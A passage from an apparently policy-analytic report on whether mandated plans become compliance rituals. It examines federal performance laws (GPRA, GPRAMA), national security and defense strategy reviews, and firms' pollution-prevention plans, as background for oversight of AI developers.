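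Some agencies did better than these averages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitored performance against its targets and moved resources when it was falling short. The Veterans Health Administration gave its regional networks data on patients' care and health, which they could use to reallocate money. A former deputy secretary of Veterans Affairs credited the act with a "fundamental rethinking" of how the department managed its programs. That official led the effort and so has reason to praise it. The commission's adjustments are better evidence because they followed from measured results.

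### Vague goals, easy measures and absent readers

Agencies often chose measures they could collect data for over more informative ones. Research agencies struggled to identify the outcomes of their work, so they counted patents, publications and citations. Many grant programs counted activities or clients, because states and cities ran the services and kept no uniform data on results. This was not always gaming. OMB wanted performance data every quarter, but a science agency cannot know this quarter whether an experiment will lead to a cure in twenty years. One manager told GAO that even if meaningful measures existed, too many outside factors affected the results for anyone to draw valid conclusions. Still, an agency that reports its publications can show steady output for years without learning whether the research was worth funding.

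Some goals were too vague for anyone to assess. For example, OMB promised that by the end of fiscal year 2024, all "high-impact service providers", the federal offices with the most important dealings with the public, would have staff with the required customer experience skills. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) points out that OMB never explained what changes in skills it wanted or how it would measure them.

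The plans also had few readers in Congress. Congress had required them, yet in 2003 only 22 percent of managers thought congressional committees paid much attention to their agency's work under GPRA. All eight of GAO's focus groups complained that Congress was reluctant to use the information, and some participants said this removed any incentive to prepare the documents well. The Congressional Research Service did find 42 laws from 1999 and 2000 with language on GPRA and performance measures, and 118 legislative reports with related passages. But a committee can mention a plan without letting it affect an appropriation, so these counts are better evidence of awareness than of use. Agencies were partly to blame. Congressional staff told GAO they wanted recurring information on matters such as whom a program served and how efficiently it ran, and the agencies' documents only partly supplied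 it.

The three-year cycle made things worse by requiring agencies to update their strategic plans in fiscal year 2000, shortly before a new president took office with different priorities. GAO called such a plan "essentially moot", and the agency then had to spend more time revising it.

OMB was inconsistent too. GPRA required it to write a performance plan for the whole government, but it published a separate plan only once in the act's first decade, in February 1998. OMB argued that the president's budget served the purpose, and GAO disagreed. OMB's instructions to agencies on annual performance plans shrank from about 39 pages in 2002 to 2 pages in 2003.

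### The Program Assessment Rating Tool

The George W. Bush administration tried to get officials with influence over budgets to read what agencies produced under the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA). From 2002 to 2008, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rated federal programs with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which covered each program's purpose and design, strategic planning, management and results. The ratings relied heavily on the goals and measures that agencies had developed under GPRA, so OMB had a reason to read them. OMB rated 234 programs in the first budget cycle and 173 in the second, and aimed to reach every program within five years.

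The share of senior executives who thought OMB paid great attention to their agency's work under GPRA rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 51 percent in 2003. The ratings also changed some decisions, and by that standard the rating tool was more than a ritual, at least inside the White House. Moynihan reports clear evidence that the ratings affected the budgets the president recommended, and weaker evidence that Congress followed those recommendations.

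To measure its effect on the people who ran the programs, researchers needed to distinguish between kinds of use of performance information, and Moynihan describes four. Purposeful use means that officials use the information to improve a program, for example by moving money or correcting a fault. Passive use means doing the minimum that the rules require. Political use means presenting the agency favorably, and perverse use means gaming. GAO's survey asks managers how much they use performance information in each of a list of activities, on a scale from "to no extent" to "to a very great extent". Moynihan treats two of the activities, refining measures and revising goals, as signs of passive use, because managers doing them use data mainly to produce more data. He counts the others, such as setting priorities, allocating resources and solving program problems, as purposeful.

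Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu applied this distinction to two surveys of federal managers in a 2012 study. They asked whether managers who were more involved in GPRA's processes, or in reviews under the rating tool, also used performance data more. *Do performance reforms change how federal managers manage?*, their summary for Brookings, reports that involvement in either generally had little direct effect on purposeful use and a stronger association with passive use. Managers who dealt with the requirements mostly responded by adjusting goals and measures, as required.

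The study also found that managers used the data more when their leaders took the system seriously and when they themselves had the discretion to act on what they learned. A manager who cannot move staff or money has little reason to study a report showing that either is in the wrong place.

Some evidence counts against the suspicion that agencies polish their reports instead of managing their programs. In *Has GPRA Increased the Availability and Use of Performance Information?*, Ellig found that managers at agencies with better GPRA reports made more use of several kinds of performance information. This does not show that reporting leads to use, because a well-led agency might write good reports and use good data without either causing the other.

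### What the 2010 act added

Congress revised the law with the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 (GPRAMA), which President Obama signed in January 2011. Budget Counsel's *Overview of the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010* (2018) traces the revision to more than 15 years of experience, which GAO had documented in many reports and summarized in its ten-year review. GPRAMA kept the plans and reports and added to them.

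Major agencies now had to choose a small set of priority goals every two years, and at least every four years OMB set goals for problems that cut across agencies. Specific people became responsible for goals. Moynihan notes that performance had once been a task for an agency's budget office, but the new law strengthened the position of specialist Performance Improvement Officers, who could raise it with agency leaders. Most importantly, leaders and managers had to meet at least quarterly to review data on the priority goals and push for progress. In 2012 OMB added a yearly strategic review, in which each agency examined its progress on all its strategic goals and objectives.

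The quarterly meeting is a routine for using performance data. Suppose a benefits agency's backlog of claims begins to grow in November. Under GPRA alone, the agency would report the missed target in its annual report, perhaps a year later, with an explanation and a promise to improve. Under GPRAMA, if reducing the backlog is a priority goal, the official responsible has to meet the agency's leaders within about three months to discuss what to do. The official can still offer excuses, but the leaders can reassign staff and will ask again next quarter.

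| | GPRA (1993) | Rating tool (2002–2008) | GPRAMA (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main product | Plans and annual reports | A rating for each program | The same plans and reports, plus a few priority goals |
| Required occasion for discussing results | Consultation with Congress on the strategic plan | OMB's review of the program | A meeting of agency leaders at least every quarter |
| Legal basis | Statute | White House policy | Statute |
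| Use that managers reported | Mostly passive | Mostly passive | More purposeful |

### Did the meetings make a difference?

*Performance Management Routines That Work?* (Moynihan and Kroll, 2016) was the first systematic study of the new law. It found that managers who had experienced the law's cross-agency goals, agency priority goals or data-driven reviews were more likely to say that they used performance data to make decisions. Among managers who took part in reviews, those who described better-run ones also reported using the data more, so holding the meeting was apparently not enough by itself. Government Executive (2016) quotes Moynihan and Kroll's conclusion that earlier reforms had failed at "making the use of performance data the norm".

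A second study, *Tools of Control?* (Kroll and Moynihan, 2021), compared all three designs using federal employee surveys from 2000, 2007, 2012–13 and 2016–17. Kroll and Moynihan tested whether employees with more exposure to each reform's routines reported more purposeful use. Overall, they did under GPRAMA. They did not under the rating tool, and its effects followed a partisan pattern. Kroll and Moynihan argue that employees are more likely to see a reform as an ideological instrument when it comes from the president alone than when Congress has written it into law.

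Later GAO figures also look encouraging. Its 2020 survey sampled about 4,000 managers at 24 agencies, of whom 56 percent responded. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021) reports that the government-wide score on an index combining several uses of performance information was significantly higher than in any earlier survey. FedScoop reported that scores had risen at 16 of the 24 agencies since 2017, and described this as the first rise since GAO created the index in 2007.

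If GPRAMA's quarterly reviews made such a difference, the index should have started rising well before 2020. Perhaps it didn't because the reviews covered only a few priority goals, so most managers never took part in one. The rise may also have had other causes. A 2018 law, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, directed agencies to make more use of evidence, and the survey took place during the first year of the pandemic, when many agencies urgently needed fresh data. GAO's index therefore supports GPRAMA less strongly than the two studies do.

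The studies rely on managers' reports about themselves, and federal managers know they are expected to say they use data. GAO does not ask for an example of a decision that the data changed. Managers who care about performance may also be more likely to return the questionnaire. These biases probably inflate the overall level of reported use. They do less to explain why purposeful use was associated with exposure to GPRAMA's routines but not with exposure to those of GPRA or the rating tool, because in every survey managers had the same reason to say they used data.

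Cause and effect are harder to establish because managers were not randomly assigned to good or bad reviews. An energetic deputy secretary might both run excellent meetings and hire people who like data, and the meetings would then get credit that belongs to the deputy secretary. Experiments can provide better evidence. Moynihan describes one in which school principals downloaded performance data more often when they had more authority over hiring and received comparisons they found useful. It recorded what people did instead of asking them, and it supports the idea that people look at data when they can act on it. However, the results may not apply to a cabinet department's quarterly reviews, which are very different from a principal's decision to download data.

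Even when managers use performance data to make decisions, results may not improve. Moynihan calls the evidence that performance systems improve government performance "remarkably thin". A manager might study the numbers, move staff in response and make things worse. The plan would not be a ritual in that case, because it influenced a decision, but it would not have prevented any harm.

### Withdrawal and return

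In the last weeks of the first Trump administration, as GPRAMA reached its tenth anniversary, OMB director Russell Vought removed OMB's oversight role and the requirements for agencies to report on performance. He argued that collecting the data was too burdensome and that the public had no interest in it. In Government Executive's *Ten Years On, How Has the Federal Performance System Performed?*, Moynihan agreed that few people read performance data on federal websites, but argued that the public still expects officials to use it. He had at first believed the system was not worth the effort, but said that the research on GPRAMA had gradually changed his mind.

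He also drew on a World Bank study of several countries. According to the study, governments typically launch a performance system with grand promises, measure too much, become disappointed and abandon it, then impose a nearly identical system on a more cynical staff a few years later. The systems that worked had kept the same framework and adjusted it, so employees could not simply wait for the next administration to drop it.

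Central reporting resumed under President Biden, but late. OMB announced its cross-agency goals in August 2022, although the law required it to publish them with the budget, which had come out five months earlier. It published quarterly updates from April 2023 to April 2024. It set no goals for information technology or federal property, two of the five management areas the law required it to cover.

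In December 2024 Congress strengthened the rules again with the Federal Agency Performance Act. The act made the yearly strategic review, previously based on OMB's instructions, a legal duty. An agency's head and chief operating officer must lead the review, identify goals at risk, and publish a summary of the results. Each cross-agency goal must have at least two leaders, one from the Executive Office of the President and one from an agency that contributes to the goal. When a set of goals ends, OMB must publish a final report comparing results with plans.

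By July 2025, GAO had closed 96 of its 114 recommendations about carrying out GPRAMA. Of the 61 addressed to OMB, 18 remained open, while all 53 addressed to other agencies were closed. Eleven of the open recommendations concerned a complete public list of federal programs, which GPRAMA required but the government still did not have. GAO says the completed work led to clearer goals and greater use of performance information.

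The count of closed recommendations can mislead, however, because GAO may close one before the agency has done what it recommended. GAO had urged OMB to publish the results of its cross-agency goals at the end of each four-year period. It marked this recommendation as implemented in April 2025 because the new act required such reports, although OMB had not yet published one under the act.

### The reviews of 2025

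GAO's *Government Performance Management* (June 2026) then examined how OMB and four agencies were applying the new act. The Department of Homeland Security had held a strategic review in 2025, but the Department of State, the Department of the Treasury and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had not.

Each of the three agencies gave a different reason for not holding a review. The State Department said it had concentrated on restructuring, and that its reviews of contracts and foreign aid had served a similar purpose. The Treasury had worked on the goals for its next strategic plan, with contributions from about 80 leaders across the department. GSA officials said OMB had told them in July 2025 not to hold a review, but they gave GAO no document containing the instruction.

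OMB's written guidance, published the following month, fully covered 10 of the law's 15 requirements for these reviews. It left out roles for several senior officials and the duty to involve outsiders who contribute to a goal. OMB also exempted agencies, in a year when a new administration takes office, from reporting results for goals that administration has dropped. GAO pointed out that the law contains no such exception. OMB had published similar exceptions since 2017, when the reviews were still based on its own instructions.

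GAO wrote to OMB in December 2025 and again in March 2026 to ask why the guidance omitted these requirements and whether the goals in the new President's Management Agenda were the cross-agency goals that the law requires. OMB had not answered by June 2026 and did not comment on the draft report. The four agencies accepted GAO's recommendations. The Treasury and GSA planned reviews in 2026, but the State Department had set no date.

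The agencies' written procedures were a poor guide to what they did. The Treasury's procedures fully met 13 of the 15 requirements and Homeland Security's fully met 12, yet the Treasury skipped its review and Homeland Security held one. Homeland Security started preparing in the fall of 2024, before the act passed, and finished in the spring of 2025, before OMB updated its guidance, so it seems to have been following an established habit more than the new law. Its officials said the review had informed leaders' decisions about resources, although GAO did not trace any particular decision to it.

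### Decay, recovery or both?

No survey shows managers relying heavily on their GPRA plans in the early years, so the law's first decade does not look much like decay. The documents also got better. In many agencies the annual plan was probably a ritual from the start, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that it did not have to be. Hollandsworth (2022) found similar variation under GPRAMA, from agencies where only headquarters used performance information, and only to comply with the law, to others where people at every level used it routinely.

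GPRAMA brought at least a partial recovery, and the lapses of 2025 are the most likely case of real decay. Treasury, for instance, had held annual reviews for years and then skipped one. But GAO looked at only four agencies, which it did not choose at random, and two of the three that skipped the review expected to resume within a year. Since GPRA's early days, much of the trouble has come around changes of president: the strategic plans that were out of date almost as soon as agencies finished them in 2000, Vought's withdrawal of the rules in January 2021, and the missed reviews of 2025. This looks more like a cycle than a steady decline, but it is still a serious weakness, because the required reviews fail just as new leaders are making their largest decisions.

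The State Department is the hardest case. Its restructuring and its reviews of foreign aid clearly involved major decisions, so its leaders were still reviewing programs. But they made those decisions outside the process that Congress designed, where they had no duty to consult the required evidence or report on each strategic goal. Officials may be right that the other reviews informed their choices, but Congress still could not compare those choices with the department's published goals.

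These events also show why a routine for using plans, such as a leadership review, is both more valuable and more fragile than a routine for reporting on them. Staff can keep writing annual reports as a ritual after leaders lose interest, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a leader read them. A leadership review requires the leaders to attend, so it stops when they lose interest. GAO could establish in a few interviews that three agencies had held no review in 2025, whereas it had needed years of surveys to find out that managers were making little use of their plans.

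## National security strategies and defense reviews

The agency reviews that lapsed in 2025 depended on the attention of department heads, and Congress has also required plans from people with even less time. Since 1986 the president has had to send Congress a National Security Strategy every year. From 1997 to 2014 the Defense Department also had to produce a Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR), a study every four years of the forces the country would need. Foreign governments read these documents, unlike most plans under GPRA, and the documents covered matters on which presidents seldom want to commit themselves. In 2016 Congress changed the law to make the main version of both documents secret.

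### A yearly report that arrives every few years

A short section of the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which mostly reorganized the Defense Department, requires a National Security Strategy. Members of Congress doubted that the country's grand strategy was coherent and that its means matched its ends, according to Snider (1995), in *The National Security Strategy*. Few doubted that the strategy existed, since the United States had been containing the Soviet Union for 40 years. Don Snider, an Army officer, drafted the 1988 strategy report while on the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy.

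The president must send Congress a national security strategy every year with the budget, and a new president must send an extra one within 150 days of taking office. Each report must describe the country's vital interests and goals, the commitments and forces that would protect them, and how the president proposes to use political, economic and military power. It must also assess whether the country's capabilities are adequate.

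| President | Years under the requirement | Reports sent |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 1987–1988 | 2 |
| George H. W. Bush | 1989–1992 | 3, the last in January 1993 |
| Clinton | 1993–2000 | 7 |
| George W. Bush | 2001–2008 | 2 |
| Obama | 2009–2016 | 2 |
| Trump | 2017–2020 | 1 |
| Biden | 2021–2024 | 1 |
| Trump | 2025 | 1 |

That makes 19 reports in 39 years, 12 of them before 2001. *National Security Strategy*, a page on the Department of Defense's history website, says the report has gone to Congress annually since 1987 but frequently comes in late or not at all.

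Some delays had good reasons. The collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe outdated the draft that Snider's successors were writing in 1989, and the Gulf War delayed the next one until August 1991, though most of it was ready in February. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2015 National Security Strategy* recounts that President Obama's second strategy slipped from 2013 to 2015, reportedly because events kept making the latest draft obsolete. Other delays are harder to excuse. President Clinton's first report went through 21 drafts in a year and a half as the Defense and State Departments fought over the text with little guidance from above. George H. W. Bush's last report mainly recorded his administration's achievements and came out just before he left office, too late to guide its decisions.

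In 1994 Senator Strom Thurmond complained that the National Security Strategy report was generally late and had "seldom met the expectations" of those who had helped to pass the act requiring it, according to History News Network's *Did President Bush Have to Submit a National Security Strategy Report*. George W. Bush later missed the deadline for his first report by more than a year.

The lateness matters because the Pentagon and other departments should base their own strategies on the president's, but in practice they don't wait for it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Waiting for the Documents* explains that when a new strategy is late, planners work from the old one, supplemented by memoranda and speeches. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that in 2010 the president's strategy came out after several of the agency documents it should have guided. If departments can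 plan for a year or more without the document, it probably has little effect on their decisions.

### Why the public text lists priorities without ranking them

Snider counted five purposes that the report must serve at once. It must explain the president's aims to Congress, to justify spending, and to foreign governments. It must please domestic supporters who want to see their issue in a document the president signs. Drafting it should produce agreement on policy within the executive branch. The report must also fit the president's wider political agenda.

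Ranking the priorities in a national security strategy would interfere with most of the document's purposes. It would offend allies near the bottom of the list and supporters whose causes ranked low. Political advisers also worry that a president who commits to a detailed strategy in writing will be "hoisted on his own petard". During the Clinton years, one White House staffer feared that a detailed report would "just provide chum for the sharks". Presidents can make the same points in speeches and adjust them every week.

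Departments have their own reasons to prefer a long list. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, officials fight to get a program or region into the text because they fear that anything left out will be easier to cut from the budget. When two departments disagree, the drafters may settle on an ambiguous phrase or give each side its own passage, so a country can appear as a partner in one section and a competitor in another. A critic called the 1990 report schizophrenic because its cautious prescriptions did not fit the transformed world it described. Snider thought this happened because officials can agree on what they are seeing far more easily than on what to do about it.

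The result is boilerplate that no single author intended. By 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service, the strategies had typically not ranked their objectives, assigned them to agencies or taken account of limited resources. The service added that the law did not require them to rank objectives or assign responsibilities. The statute requires "a comprehensive description and discussion", and a comprehensive document tends not to be selective.

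Officials may choose between priorities outside the public strategy. By the time the first one was published, President Reagan's National Security Council had produced more than 250 classified directives, which officials regarded as the working strategies for particular problems. This is decoupling, but it is fairly innocent, since nobody expected the public report to contain military secrets.

### The classified report

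Goldwater-Nichols originally required each report in both classified and unclassified form, but recent administrations reportedly never wrote the classified version. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, Congress changed the law so that the president must send a classified report and may add an unclassified summary. The amendment removed one excuse for vagueness, but it did not require a ranking or give Congress a new way to make a president comply.

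The strategy that the White House released in December 2025 shows how little the change achieved. Defense One's *‘Make Europe Great Again’ and more from a longer version* (2025) described an unpublished text that had circulated before the release. The text named Austria, Hungary, Italy and Poland as countries to pull away from the European Union, and proposed a new "Core 5" of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan. A White House spokeswoman replied that "No alternative, private, or classified version exists". Neither account suggests that Congress was getting the candid report it had asked for. If she was right, the administration had published the optional document without writing the mandatory one, while Defense One's account would mean that a franker strategy had been drafted and its frank parts kept out of print.

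The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) dismisses earlier strategies as "laundry lists of wishes" and says a strategy must "evaluate, sort, and prioritize". It narrows its focus somewhat, to five "core, vital" foreign-policy interests, but these follow twelve paragraphs on what the country wants overall, from missile defense to "spiritual and cultural health".

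### The Quadrennial Defense Review

The QDR had a narrower subject and a much more demanding statute. Congress ordered a single review for 1997, then made the requirement permanent, and further reviews followed in 2001, 2006, 2010 and 2014. The Defense Department had to examine its strategy, forces, equipment plans, bases and budget for the next 20 years. The law required details such as how much warning of a war planners were assuming and what size of force would carry out the strategy at "a low-to-moderate level of risk".

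Auditors could therefore check a QDR against a list. GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2010) found that the department had fully addressed 6 of the 17 required items that year, partly addressed 7 and not directly addressed 4. The four were the role of the reserves, possible changes to the military's command structure, the ratio of combat troops to support troops, and the extent to which the country would have to move forces from one war to another if two broke out together. A strategy ought to settle trade-offs like the last two. Defense officials replied that some matters belonged in separate studies and that others were hard to summarize. GAO checked only whether the review addressed each item and did not judge the quality of the analysis, so even the six fully addressed items are little evidence of whether anyone used the review.

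The House Armed Services Committee saw the omissions as part of a longer decline, writing in 2014 that the QDR had "grown less compliant with the law over time". Two years later the committee's chairman, Mac Thornberry, dismissed the review as a budget justification rather than a strategy document, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *So Long, QDR*.

Some evidence supports Thornberry's charge. The law required the department to make its QDR recommendations independently of its budget request. But in 2013 Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel ordered a separate review of how the Pentagon could live with deep spending cuts, and officials intended that review to anchor the 2014 QDR. They said the review had produced ideas and that the QDR would help with the hard choices. But CSBA, a defense think tank, had observed in *The 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review* (2010) that QDRs tended to put such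 choices off.

Thornberry's complaint is hard to reconcile with the criticism that the National Security Strategy ignores resources. A defense plan should take account of money, and the problem arises when the budget is already fixed and planners are expected to justify it. Telling whether planners worked within a budget or merely justified it would require knowing which programs gained or lost money because of the review.

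Few officials were satisfied with the defense reviews. RAND's *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* examined a dozen major reviews over 25 years and found that the way the Pentagon staffed and wrote them favored the status quo. Reviews mattered more when they came early in an administration and when senior leaders took an interest. GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002) similarly found that the Secretary's sustained involvement helped the 2001 review and a late start hurt it.

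In *Au Revoir QDR*, Brimley and Schulman (2016), who had both worked on recent reviews at the Pentagon, put most of the blame on making the final document public. They explained that the meetings, war games and analysis behind a QDR were mostly secret. Staff and senior leaders fought "semantic battles" to turn classified analysis into public prose, and then often had to turn that prose back into classified instructions that the armed services could use.

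That account is persuasive about the wasted effort, but writing for the public can't explain everything that was missing. In 2010 the department also gave the congressional defense committees a classified supplement. GAO counted material from either document, and 11 of the 17 items were still missing or incomplete.

### The National Defense Strategy

Congress first renamed the QDR and required more information about risks and trade-offs. In 2016, before the next review was due, it replaced the reviews with a National Defense Strategy. Secretaries Donald Rumsfeld and Robert Gates had already issued documents under that name in 2005 and 2008, when no law required them to.

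| | Quadrennial Defense Review | National Defense Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | Public report | Classified, with an unclassified summary |
| Addressed to | Congress and the public | The armed services and defense agencies, as well as the congressional defense committees |
| Central content | A list of topics, 17 by 2010 | Priority missions, a framework for ranking threats and accepting risk, five years of major investments |
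| Between editions | Nothing comparable | The Secretary assesses the strategy every February |
| Outside review | A panel of experts, set up by the Secretary under the 2014 rules | A commission chartered by Congress |

The Secretary became more clearly the strategy's author, issuing it as an order to subordinates. Brimley and Schulman hoped this would end the "least-common-denominator product of the bureaucracy". They wanted the Secretary to name one official responsible for each part of the strategy. If the strategy required the Navy and Air Force to develop long-range drones and nothing happened for a year, the Secretary could demand to know why, which would be a use routine. The Senate had proposed a new strategy every year, which might have forced such a conversation. The final law required a new strategy only every four years, plus an annual assessment that a Secretary could easily treat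 as another reporting routine.

The first results were encouraging in that the new strategies ranked threats. The 2014 QDR had treated Russia and China as both threats and possible partners. The 2018 strategy put competition with them ahead of terrorism, and the 2022 strategy put China ahead of Russia. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites a Politico report that the shift of 2017–18 influenced "everything from budgets to programs to training". This is a journalist's summary and not a measurement, but similar claims about the later QDRs are uncommon.

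The public, however, learned fewer details. The public versions of the new National Defense Strategies average 18 pages, compared with 86 for the Quadrennial Defense Reviews, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*. Apart from dates, the 2022 public strategy contained no numbers.

Congress also received critical reviews from outside commissions. The first commission warned in a consensus report, USIP's *Providing for the Common Defense*, that American military advantages were eroding. Its successor, the Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024), had eight members appointed by congressional leaders. Its unanimous report objected that the 2022 strategy promoted "integrated deterrence", the coordinated use of military and other national power, without presenting a plan for it. The commission also judged the strategy's assumptions about the size of the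 force inadequate for simultaneous wars in several regions. The members, some of whom had served on earlier commissions, admitted that past warnings, "however clear", had not fixed the problems. Independent review can evidently expose a plan's weaknesses without getting them fixed.

The latest strategy, released on January 23, 2026, ranks four priorities: defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden, and building up the arms industry. Critics of the QDR had wanted a strategy in this form for years. But CSIS describes it as a second policy document rather than a guide to implementation, and counts 47 references to the president. CSIS could not establish whether a classified version exists.

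The ranking is also a poor guide to what the strategy changed. The naval buildup in the Caribbean fits the strategy's emphasis on the Western Hemisphere, but it began in the summer of 2025, months before publication. Homeland missions were the top priority but occupied less than 1 percent of military personnel. The administration's next budget was due within weeks of the release, so the strategy could have shaped it only through drafts, which had reportedly been circulating since September.

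### Why governments keep holding reviews

The QDR became a model despite this record. In an article for the *Journal of Public Policy*, Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, concluded that politics drove agencies' major strategic reviews more than the search for ideas did. Another of Tama's studies, published by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016), compares the QDR with similar reviews at the Departments of Homeland Security, State and Energy. Policymakers outside the Pentagon thought better of the QDR than defense officials did, and their admiration led to the other three reviews. The pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's account of procedures that spread because they look like good management.

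The two departments that copied the defense review got different results. Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to rank its missions and identify a budget plan, but the department's first review, in 2010, opened with a disclaimer that it was "not a resource prioritization document". Secretary of State Hillary Clinton ordered a review that no law required, and its report called for specific changes in her department's focus and organization. Tama's finding is about why leaders order reviews, and a leader with political motives may still put a review to use. A Secretary who wants to reorganize a department has good reason to order a study that recommends it, and the study then helps to carry out the decision even if it did not produce the idea.

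People who have drafted these documents tend to defend the process of writing them more than the finished text. Snider, who was scathing about long-range planning in the executive branch, thought the process was of "immense substantive value" to a new administration. Political appointees have to write down their plans, discover where they conflict with other departments' plans, and work out a common position. "It is simply impossible to document a strategy where none exists", he wrote. He gave his own 1988 report an A for its idea of combining economic, diplomatic and military tools in each region, but no more than a C for the results. Still, he was confident that the officials who took part were more prepared to work that way afterwards. He also thought that two full reviews per presidential term would be enough and that yearly reviews were too frequent.

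Brimley and Schulman make a similar case for the QDR. They credit the reviews with helping to expand special operations forces, drones and training for foreign armies, and note that many of these shifts lasted through Republican and Democratic administrations. They also value the published reports as records of what Pentagon leaders believed at the time. These are insiders' judgments of their own work, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would have pushed the Pentagon toward several of the same changes without any review. Still, drafting a plan could plausibly change an organization, at least the first time.

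### Candor against public scrutiny

A public strategy has to avoid offending allies, informing enemies and giving political opponents lines to quote. According to CSIS, the public text of the 2026 strategy does not mention Taiwan, but classified interim guidance from March 2025 reportedly made preventing a Chinese seizure of the island the department's "sole pacing scenario", meaning the one against which it measures its forces. Planners could act on that guidance, but no government would be eager to publish it.

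Secrecy allows such candor but doesn't ensure it, as the gaps in the QDR's classified supplement showed. It also makes neglect harder to see. Anyone could tell that no National Security Strategy appeared in 2016, but when the required document is classified, outsiders may not know whether it exists and have to take an official's word for what it contains. Secrecy also leaves the public less informed. The 2024 commission complained that government leaders had "inadequately informed" Americans about the threats they faced and what it would cost to meet them. It considered public support crucial to all its recommendations, but an 18-page summary without numbers is unlikely to win much support.

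Confidential disclosure to an overseer does not remove the pressure to write carefully either. The House version of the 2016 reforms would have sent Congress the Secretary's internal guidance on spending and war plans. Brimley and Schulman favored a classified strategy but opposed sharing this guidance, because they thought officials would expect leaks and word it with Congress's reaction in mind. They preferred to let the Secretary write frankly to subordinates and have Congress judge the results. That is reasonable where results arrive regularly, as with a late ship or an over-budget aircraft, but it works much less well for preparations against a rare catastrophe.

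A better compromise is to let independent reviewers read the secret version and publish their findings. For the 2010 QDR, GAO read the classified supplement and told the public which items were missing without revealing any secrets. The law then gave the Secretary 30 days to address the items that GAO had marked as not directly addressed. The same arrangement could check the redactions in an AI developer's framework. It requires a list specific enough to check, a reviewer with a right to the full text, and a deadline for the reply, all of which the National Security Strategy lacks.

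## Safety and risk plans required of private firms

AI developers are private firms, so the documents that governments have required from other firms may predict their behavior better than the government's own plans do. A president isn't fined for sending the National Security Strategy two years late, and a federal department doesn't lose customers if it ignores its strategic plan. A firm can lose money over a plan that a regulator enforces, which gives it a reason to plan seriously and also a reason to promise very little. Four cases show how firms have responded to such requirements: factories' plans for preventing pollution, large banks' plans for their own failure, the risk sections of company filings, and the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

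### Why a regulator would ask for a plan

Regulators usually tell a factory either what equipment to install or how much pollution it may release. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, described a third approach, in which a firm must plan for a risk but decides what the plan contains. They thought management-based regulation most useful where regulators cannot easily measure the harm, which makes limits hard to enforce, and where firms differ so much or change so fast that no single technology would suit them all.

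They modeled the firm as making two decisions. It first decides whether to plan properly, at a cost *C*. After seeing what the plan recommends, it decides whether to carry the plan out. Carrying it out is worth *M* to the firm. *M* can be negative, and the firm learns it only by planning. Without regulation, the firm will plan only if the expected value of *M* is greater than *C*, and will act on the plan only if *M* is positive.

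What the regulator has to enforce depends on these numbers. Some firms would save money by acting on a plan but don't expect enough savings to bother looking for them. For these firms a duty to plan is enough, because they will carry out a profitable plan without being told to. Other firms would plan anyway, but the safety measures would cost them more than they gain, so the regulator has to make them carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer suspected that the most common case combines both problems, so that the regulator has to check both that firms plan and that they do what they planned.

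Requiring firms to carry out their plans, but not to plan, can discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will spend up to that much on planning. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a hazard that costs $2 million to fix, and that the regulator would force the firm to fix it. This adds an expected cost of $200,000, which turns the gain into an expected loss of $100,000, and a firm that can choose would rather not plan. A firm that is required to plan still has a reason to write down only the hazards that are cheap to fix.

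### Pollution-prevention plans

Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 required firms to write plans but not to follow them. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the law to a cluster of childhood leukemia cases in Woburn that many residents blamed on toxic waste. By the late 1980s, an environmental group seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many chemicals, so industry negotiated the planning law instead.

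Under the act, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace them through the plant and look for ways to use less. A state-authorized planner must certify that the resulting plan meets the law's criteria, but the firm does not have to carry it out, and the public cannot read it. The core requirement, to evaluate "appropriate technologies, procedures and training programs", is also vague. On paper, these rules seem very likely to produce compliance rituals.

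Yet about 80 percent of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified while planning. The state reported that firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41 percent between 1990 and 1999 and their emissions by 87 percent, and credited the act with at least part of the decline. However, emissions also fell faster than the national average in many New England states that had no comparable law, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, so a comparison group is needed to tell what the planning achieved.

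Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and the others did not. In *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), the environmental economist Lori Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared those under planning laws with the rest. The plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more pounds than the others. They were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards.

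According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), the effect Bennear found was 30 percent lower emissions, but the difference had disappeared six years after the rules took effect.

A 30 percent reduction is large for laws that mainly required paperwork. For the first few years, at least, many of these plans clearly changed what firms did. The later disappearance of the effect is the most direct evidence of decay in any of the cases so far, but it has at least three possible explanations. Managers may have lost interest and started copying the previous year's plan. They may instead have made the cheap reductions early and been left with expensive projects that the law did not require them to carry out. Or plants in other states may have adopted the same methods and caught up, closing the gap even though no firm reduced its efforts.

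Under either of the first two explanations, the plans had become a ritual because they no longer identified anything worth doing, even if the people writing them were diligent. This is a fairly innocent kind of ritual, and the sensible response might be to require plans less often. Under the third explanation, the plans could still have been useful in year seven. Comparing a plant's first plan with its seventh would help distinguish between the explanations.

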